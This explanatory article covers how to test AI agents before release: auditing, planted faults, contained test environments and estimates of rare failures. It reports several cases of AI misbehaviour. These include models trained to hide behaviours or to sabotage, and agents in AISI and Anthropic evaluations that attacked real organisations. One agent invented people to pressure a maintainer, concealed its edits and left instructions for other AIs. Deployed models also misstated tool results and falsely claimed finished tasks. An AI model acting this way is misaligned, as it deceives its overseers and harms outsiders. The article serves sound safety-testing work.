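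The method is hard to apply to free text, because nobody knows the probability of every possible message. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to an artificial distribution of prompts. A program draws prompts at random, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates variations on them and repeats the process. It uses the fractions it keeps to estimate the probability that a prompt's response crosses a chosen threshold. If it keeps the most extreme tenth of the prompts twice, and 30% of the final batch crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

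The program could find excessively long responses and estimate their probability with as few as 200 evaluations. It did so across 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are strings of word fragments that no customer would write, so Eshra and colleagues offer the probabilities for comparing models, not as estimates of what happens in real use. Length is also easy to measure on a continuous scale, which makes it a convenient target for this kind of search.

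### Judging whether the search was thorough

Any of these searches can stop finding new failures because few remain or because the method can't find the others. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) used software to generate tests of agents in two simulated settings and increased the number of tests from 10 to 100. Larger sets revealed more kinds of unsafe behaviour that existing safety rules didn't cover, but each increase added fewer than the one before. A company can use that levelling off to judge when more testing with one method is no longer worthwhile, but not to predict what another method would find.

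A more direct check is to plant faults and count how many the testers find. The refund company could secretly prepare ten faulty versions of its agent. In one, the payment tool no longer recognises repeated requests. In another, the instructions tell the agent to close every case within five minutes. If the testers find eight of the ten planted faults and 24 failures that nobody planted, the company could estimate that there are 24 / 0.8 = 30 unplanted failures in total. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the others, but they are probably easier, since the person who planted them had to think of them.

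Automated auditors miss many planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An auditing agent then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

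When the agent could also read transcripts from the original Petri, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It spotted excessive deference to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but a planted concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs instead of 60. Petri's standard scenarios at the time mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so they could distract the agent as well as help it. A company that uses two methods should look at the results of each separately as well as together.

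How researchers plant a fault also affects the result. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. Some attempts to plant a fault may fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Before the refund company blames its testers for missing a fault, it should confirm that the faulty agent pays twice.

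An auditor's summary can miss problems that the auditor flagged in individual transcripts. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The flagged sabotage was lost among thousands of transcripts with milder problems. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, so the result is weak evidence about models that do. The refund company should have someone read the worst transcripts even when the averages look good.

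The company can also estimate how many failures remain undiscovered without planting faults, by having two teams search independently and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 30 failures and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the failures, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. Together the teams have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38, so an estimated 12 remain undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the first team's count times the second's, divided by the number in common. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

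The estimate is too low when some failures are hard for both teams to find. Suppose there are 140 failures, 40 of them easy to find and 100 hard. Each team finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, or 20 + 10 = 30. On average, the teams have ten easy failures and one hard one in common, so the formula gives 30 × 30 / 11, or about 82. Because the overlap is almost entirely easy failures, each team appears to have found 37% of the total when it has found only 21%. Failures that neither team could ever find don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

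If one team concentrates on payments and the other on customer data, though, their lists will have few failures in common, and the formula will give too high a total. The company also has to decide when two failures are the same. If it had treated a double payment in pounds as different from one in euros, and so counted only nine failures in common instead of 12, the estimate would have risen from 50 to 67. The lists would also have been longer, which would have raised the estimate further.

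The estimate means little unless both teams search the whole system without seeing each other's work and think differently. Two automated auditors built on the same model are likely to overlook the same things, so their lists will agree closely and the estimated number of undiscovered failures will be too low. The company would learn more by comparing an automated auditor's list with one from people who have spent years handling refunds.

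## Building a test environment that is realistic and contained

Once the refund company has a list of edge cases, it needs somewhere to test them. If it tested double payments on a shop's own account, it would pay real customers twice. The test environment has to resemble the shop closely enough that the agent makes the same mistakes there, and it has to keep those mistakes from affecting anyone outside.

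### Imitated tools, working copies, old records and live trials

The quickest way to build an environment is to have a language model simulate the tools. When the agent orders a refund, a second model reads the request and writes a plausible reply, such as a confirmation with a payment number. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it found would also have been failures in the real world. The safest agent failed in about 24% of cases. That agent ran on a model that is now many generations old, so the figures are dated, but the method is still in use. Petri's auditor generates tool replies in much the same way.

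When a model simulates the tools, researchers can also run tests that would be reckless with real ones. Anthropic describes one such test in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that the model could cheat on, then gave it simulated hacking exercises in which another model wrote every tool reply. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested on the same exercises went as far.

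Researchers at AISI have used simulations to look for similar behaviour in unaltered models. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, which tests the environment as much as the models.

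A model that imitates a payment service has no ledger unless someone gives it one. If the refund agent orders the same 40 euros twice, the model might confirm both payments, or it might reply that the order has already been refunded. Both replies are plausible, so the test gives little evidence of what the real service would do. Li's slow payments are even harder to imitate because they depend on exactly when each request takes effect. Testers can use imitated tools to see what an agent will attempt, but the tools are much less reliable for predicting what would happen next.

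The company needs test software that keeps accounts so that it can see a double payment. It can run a copy of the order database and the payment tool, with a stand-in for the payment provider that records each payment without moving any money. Li's six simulated services worked like this. Engineers can delay a payment for three minutes, or shut down a service halfway through a task, and see what the rest of the software does. Building the copy and keeping it up to date takes work. If the real provider rejects a reused key when the amount has changed but the stand-in accepts it, the agent will pass the test and then get stuck in the real shop.

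Replaying the shops' old records takes less work than building a working copy. In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, recommends continuous testing against production traces, which are logs of real work. A tester can stop the replay where an employee made a decision and see what the agent would do. But the record contains only the replies to what the employee did. If the agent does something else, the tester needs a working copy to see what would happen next.

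Only a trial on the live system shows how the real provider, the banks and the customers react. Hunt suggests giving an agent read-only access first, then narrow permission to make changes, with human approval and limits on transactions. The refund agent might begin by proposing refunds for an employee to pay. Later it might pay refunds itself, up to 50 a day and at most 20 euros each. If it paid every refund twice, the shop would lose up to an extra 1,000 euros a day.

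At 50 a day, though, the agent would need almost 55 years to get through the million tasks the company expects each month. A live trial is therefore unlikely to include a task that combines an outage, a foreign currency and a bank dispute. It is more useful for checking how well the copy matches the shop. If payments never take longer than ten seconds in the copy but sometimes take two minutes in the shop, the engineers know to correct the copy's payment times.

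### Comparing the state before and after a run

To check consequences, the tester records the state of the environment before and after a run, then compares the difference with the changes the task should have caused. A missing or extra change is a failure. For the refund agent, the comparison should cover at least the payments ledger, the customer records and the messages sent.

Suppose the tester gives the agent the case of the broken 40-euro kettle and delays the first payment by three minutes. The agent orders the refund at 10:00, and the request times out after 30 seconds. The agent checks the ledger, finds no payment and orders the refund again. This time the payment goes through immediately. The agent checks the ledger again, sees 40 euros, marks the order as refunded, writes the customer an apology and closes the case at 10:01. At 10:03 the first payment also goes through, so the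 customer has been refunded twice.

| Record | Before the run | What should change | State at 10:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments ledger | No refund on this order | One refund of 40 euros | Two refunds of 40 euros |
| The customer's record | Order delivered | Order refunded | Order refunded |
| Other customers' records | As the tester set them up | Nothing | No change |
| Messages sent | None | One, announcing 40 euros | One, announcing 40 euros |

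Anyone who read the transcript would see a careful agent that checked the records before and after it retried. A grader that compared the records at 10:01, when the agent closed the case, would also pass it, because the ledger still showed only one payment. The tester has to keep the environment running past the longest delay in the test. This needn't take long if the environment has its own clock that engineers can speed up.

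Some records change without the agent doing anything. The database may update timestamps, and an overnight program may archive old orders. The tester can run the environment for the same period without the agent, note what changes, and ignore those changes when judging the runs with the agent. If the shop's fraud software flags the customer because of her two refunds, the tester will still see the flag in the comparison, since it wouldn't occur in the run without the agent.

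The comparison should cover every customer, since an agent that merges the wrong accounts damages the records of someone who never wrote to the shop. The company also needs a permanent log of each action, like Li's ledger, to detect when the agent deletes a record and then restores it.

Even a thorough comparison covers only the systems somebody thought to record. If the agent writes to a stranger on the internet, the shop's ledger and customer records will look normal.

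### How a test by AISI reached real people

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI made 122 runs with seven models. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. It had also given the agents access to the open internet, both because a real attacker would have it and so that they could download tools.

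On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test systems through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July.

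AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people, and tried to leave instructions where other AI systems might follow them. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no harm from these incidents, but it says that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

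AISI says that the agents reached the internet through a connection it had given them, and that none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. It lists several causes. The agents persisted with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made success seem impossible without going beyond the task, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for this evaluation, so the alert came from general security monitoring after the damage could already have happened.

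AISI warns against reading too much into the numbers. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not separate incidents. AISI doesn't know how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and the models were not on sale in the configurations it tested. The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Testers can prevent this in a sealed environment by resetting it between runs, which they can't do with the internet. The influence of earlier runs on later ones is enough to make nine out of 43 a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this.

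AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access is no longer granted by default, and staff have to justify it for each evaluation. AISI also said it would check that tasks can be solved by the intended route and search its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

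### Anthropic's four incidents

AISI had opened its connection to the internet on purpose. Anthropic had four incidents in which it didn't know that a connection existed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that the company began after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models on 21 July. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It also scanned a wider set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

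The same outside partner, Irregular, built all four exercises. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret information it had to find.

In the Claude Opus 4.7 case, the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model attacked the real company in four runs, and continued after identifying it as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it determined that the company was unrelated to the exercise. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the run, it usually kept attacking. An early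 version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It has since found that Mythos 5 also used poor reasoning to convince itself that real targets were simulated, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been sealed as intended.

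It is hard to know how common such incidents are. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that Anthropic has asked to investigate its incidents, reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents.

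### Why realism makes containment harder

Testing a model without internet access can make it look less dangerous than it is, because a criminal using it would have that access, but testing it with access can harm people who never agreed to take part. Since the summer's incidents, developers and evaluators have moved towards containment. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI will no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. AISI hopes to keep more realism in its tests with finer network controls, which can allow some connections and block others.

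Realism can also make it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test. Designers fill cyber ranges with convincing companies and websites so that agents will treat them as real. An agent that reaches a real company by accident then has little reason to think that the company is not part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. If an engineer has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas a claim that there is no internet is false and adds to the agent's confusion.

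Designers can avoid some of the confusion without making the exercise less realistic. They can check that no real company uses the fictional target's name, and put copies of the necessary tools inside the environment so that the agent has no reason to download them.

Instructions can't contain an agent that ignores them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told TechTarget that companies should enforce limits on agents by technical means. In a follow-up to its incident report, AISI (2026) likewise writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Technical barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's did, so Anthropic wants evaluators to have the model under test try to break out before the real runs begin, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

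The refund company has an easier choice, because its agent doesn't need the open internet. The main danger is that real information will end up in the copy. If engineers copy a shop's customer database with the email addresses still in it, the agent could send hundreds of refund notices to real people. A copied settings file might also contain a password for the live payment account, like the token the coding agent found at PocketOS.

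The company can fill the copy with invented customers, send every outgoing message to an internal mailbox, and use payment credentials that cannot move money. The agent would still receive the same replies from its tools, so the tests would lose very little except the reactions of real customers, which another model or an employee would have to imitate.

### Checks before a run

The precautions that AISI and Anthropic adopted after their incidents overlap with those in the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026. The refund company could adapt them into a short list:

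- **The agent can finish the task as intended.** A person should complete it first, using only the tools and information that the agent will have.
- **The instructions state the limits.** They should name the systems and actions that are allowed, and tell the agent not to contact anyone outside the test.
- **Someone has justified each kind of access.** The agent should have only the permissions that the test requires, with credentials that expire soon. Before every run, someone should also try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.
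- **Someone can stop the run.** A monitor should follow the agent's actions live and be able to block them, and staff should practise shutting everything down.

In several of the refund company's best tests, the agent cannot properly pay the refund at once, but it must still have an acceptable way to finish. If the 600-euro washing machine comes back while no manager is on duty, the agent can leave the case for the manager and tell the customer when to expect an answer. The environment has to make this possible, for example by including the queue where cases wait for approval. If the engineers forgot the queue, the agent would have no acceptable way to finish, and they would be partly at fault if it split the refund.

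Testers sometimes want a task with no acceptable solution, to see how far an agent will go to complete it. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a deliberately faulty exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. In a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, though only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because these rates are high, testers should run such tasks only in their most tightly sealed environment.

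## Estimating how often a rare failure will happen

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%, so the company will most likely see no double payments. If the agent handles a million tasks a month after release, about 100 of them will result in double payments.

A red team or an automated auditor might find the double payment much sooner, but wouldn't measure how often it happens. To measure that, testers need tasks drawn from the agent's operating conditions. If the failure is rare, they need many more tasks or a way to learn more from each one.

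### The rule of three

If the agent fails in a share p of tasks, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose it has passed all n. The tester wants to know how high p could be before that record would be surprising, and statisticians usually call a result surprising if its chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest such p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

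| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that fails 1,000 times a month would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the company can rule out that many failures with no more than 95% confidence. The 1,000 figure is an upper limit rather than the number of failures to expect, and the true number may well be zero.

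If the agent fails once in the n tests, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it is about 6.3/n. The estimate of 40 split refunds a month is based on only four splits in 1,000 simulated returns, and the same kind of calculation gives it a 95% range of about 11 to 102.

According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank runs 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes. At ten minutes per 100 tests, the refund company would need about two days for 30,000 tests and almost seven months for three million. Running tests in parallel would shorten this, but the company would still have to pay for every run.

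### When testing would take centuries

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software for jobs such as flying an aircraft, where the acceptable chance of failure might be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that reliable would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so to see a single failure, engineers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for about 114 years.

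Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. They extended that trend and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

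Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate they used for American roads, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure for the distance a driverless car would need to cover to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years, and they would have to do it without a single death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars. (Waymo has since covered a distance of that order, but mostly with paying passengers.)

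The refund company has a much easier task because it can tolerate a failure rate above one in a billion and can run simulated refunds faster than real ones. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish even very low failure rates for a slow system if they can test it quickly enough. If the company needs a rate lower than it can test for, it has to achieve that rate through design. For example, a payment tool that reliably recognises repeated requests prevents double payments caused by such requests, whether they would have happened once in 10,000 tasks or once in 10 million.

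### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A system that passes a task once may still fail it in 5% of runs, so testers learn more by measuring how likely the system is to fail each task.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and a few have a much higher one. The highest probability in a set of queries tends to grow with the size of the set, because a larger set is more likely to include a query with an unusually high probability. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is often regular enough to forecast.

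To make the growth follow a straight line, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a tester can extend the line as far as needed without predicting a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, each tenfold increase in the number of observations raises the expected record by about the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

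As a simplified example with only two points, suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries start at p = 0.01 and the riskiest 0.1% start at p = 0.05. Their scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so the score rises by 0.43 when the queries become ten times rarer. Adding 0.43 to −1.10 twice gives a forecast score for the riskiest 0.001%.

| Riskiest share of queries | Elicitation probability p | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
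| 1% | 0.01 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 (measured) | 3.00 | −1.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.14 (forecast) | 1.95 | −0.67 |
| 0.001% | 0.28 (forecast) | 1.27 | −0.24 |

So a tester who has tried 1,000 queries and seen none fail more than occasionally would predict that the worst of 100,000 queries fails more than a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 topics and checked whether a small sample could predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% did, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. For safety,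 a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a less hostile setting, they also gave a model 100,000 different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts missed the highest probability by 0.05 on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does with real tools.

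The main difficulty for the refund agent is cost. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model's calculations, without repeating the query. The company can't do this for a double payment, which depends on a series of tool calls and on how the payment service responds. It would have to run each task perhaps 100 times, so testing 1,000 tasks would take 100,000 runs. For the same money, it could run 100,000 different tasks once each. If all of those passed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 30 double payments a month, without any forecasting. The company could save some runs by dropping tasks that look safe early on, as Jones and colleagues suggest, since the line depends only on the highest scores.

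### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

The company could also adapt the staged search that Eshra and colleagues used to find excessively long responses. Suppose it can score how close a simulated refund came to a double payment. It runs 1,000 tasks drawn from its operating conditions and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It then makes small changes to those 100, such as a slightly later reply from the payment service, and rejects any change that lowers a task's score below the lowest of the original 100 scores. It continues until it has 1,000 tasks again, all of which score in the range of the worst tenth of ordinary tasks.

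The company repeats this twice more, so the last batch represents the worst thousandth of tasks. If 20% of the tasks in that batch end in a double payment, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 200 double payments a month. The search takes 3,700 runs, because each later batch includes 100 tasks already run. An ordinary sample of 3,700 tasks would contain fewer than one double payment on average.

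The calculation is valid only if the changed tasks appear in proportion to how common they are in ordinary use. If the program accepted every change that raised the score, the batches would fill with bizarre cases and the product would no longer estimate the probability of the failure. Standard sampling algorithms accept or reject changes in a way that preserves these proportions.

Eshra and colleagues call their version RareTrap, and one of their results closely resembles this example. They estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would produce a response of at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments). The longest tenth of responses began at 492 tokens, the longest hundredth at 1,022 and the longest thousandth at 2,243. About 23% of the final batch reached 6,000 tokens, which gave an estimate of 0.00023 after 3,700 runs. In four other cases, they compared the method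 with ordinary sampling, and the average estimates agreed within the margin of error. They did not make this comparison for much rarer events.

The 0.00023 estimate applies to artificial prompts, not to those Claude's real customers send. RareTrap needs a mathematically defined distribution of prompts, so a program builds each one by converting 200 random numbers into 40 word fragments from a chosen model's vocabulary. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts for Claude. The failure rate also depends heavily on which vocabulary is used. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models produced at least 20,000 tokens for 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but for only 0.9% of those built from another model's. Neither percentage is the model's true failure rate, because a failure rate always depends on both the model and the set of inputs.

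If the refund company used its own simulated customers instead, the estimate would be as realistic as its simulator.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Testers can also include dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose payments time out in 2% of real tasks. In an ordinary sample of 1,000 tests, about 20 would include a timeout. The company instead makes the payment time out in 500 of its 1,000 tests, and the agent pays twice in five of those 500. Timeouts are 25 times as common in these tests as in real use, so each of the five failures counts as 1/25 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 5/25 failures in 1,000 tests, or 0.0002.

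In general, the tester weights each failure by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The tester has to know both probabilities. If payments really time out in 4% of tasks, the estimate should be twice as high. Every kind of case that can fail in real use must have some chance of appearing in the test, because weighting can't account for a case that never appears there.

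Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such rates on three very small language models. They picked single-token outputs that occurred for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and established the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the chosen token, gave the best estimates.

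Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't require finding a failure. These methods use the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often the activations would combine to produce the rare output. They did worse than importance sampling, but an estimate is sometimes possible when a search is hopeless. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a particular result, yet the probability of that result is easy to calculate.

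A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), showed that this weakness matters in practice. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated zero. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that moves through the model's internal states in stages, much as RareTrap moves through prompts. Its estimates were generally more accurate than those of the best earlier method that used internal states, which tended to overestimate. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the earlier method did better. The refund company must also decide which error is worse, since an estimate that is too low costs it money after launch and one that is too high delays the launch.

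Importance sampling can also show how a model's answers vary when it receives the same request repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. To measure such rates with fewer tries, they altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, then weighted each harmful answer according to how likely the unaltered model was to write it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for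 one version of a request is a poor guide to the others.

The refund company probably can't use this last technique, because it rents its model and can't alter the model's internal activity. It can still control how often the payment service times out.

### Replaying real conversations

The methods so far depend on someone describing real use in numbers. A developer that already has millions of users can take a sample of what they actually wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

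1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model grades the replies for a fixed list of known misbehaviours, and the share of each becomes the prediction.
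5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For three, they worked out retrospectively what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they committed to predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20.

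| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Praising or assisting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
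| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, misstatements about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

The last row shows the largest error. It covers calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the software that serves real users. They estimate that without those differences, every prediction would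 have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate.

It takes much less effort to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and it was no better on average. It did better in eight of the 11 cases where there was a substantial change. Developers most need a warning in such cases, but they don't know in advance which ones those are.

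Agreement between the predicted and observed rates doesn't prove that either is correct, because the same grader produced both. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results, it does so both before and after release, and the two rates still match.

The method becomes much less precise for rare events. The rate predicted for extremism, 1.3 in 100,000, amounts to only two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for unknown misbehaviours in GPT-5.4, and assumed that their audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new misbehaviours more common than about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. With equally good data, the refund company could still miss a failure that happens 28 times a month. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million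 conversations. A simulation of one million would have a 9.5% chance of including it, the same as the refund company's chance of seeing its double payment in 1,000 tests.

Tools make the simulation harder, because an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model then tried to tell the imitation from the real session, and at first it was wrong only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would give. But a convincing reply can still be wrong about whether a late payment went through.

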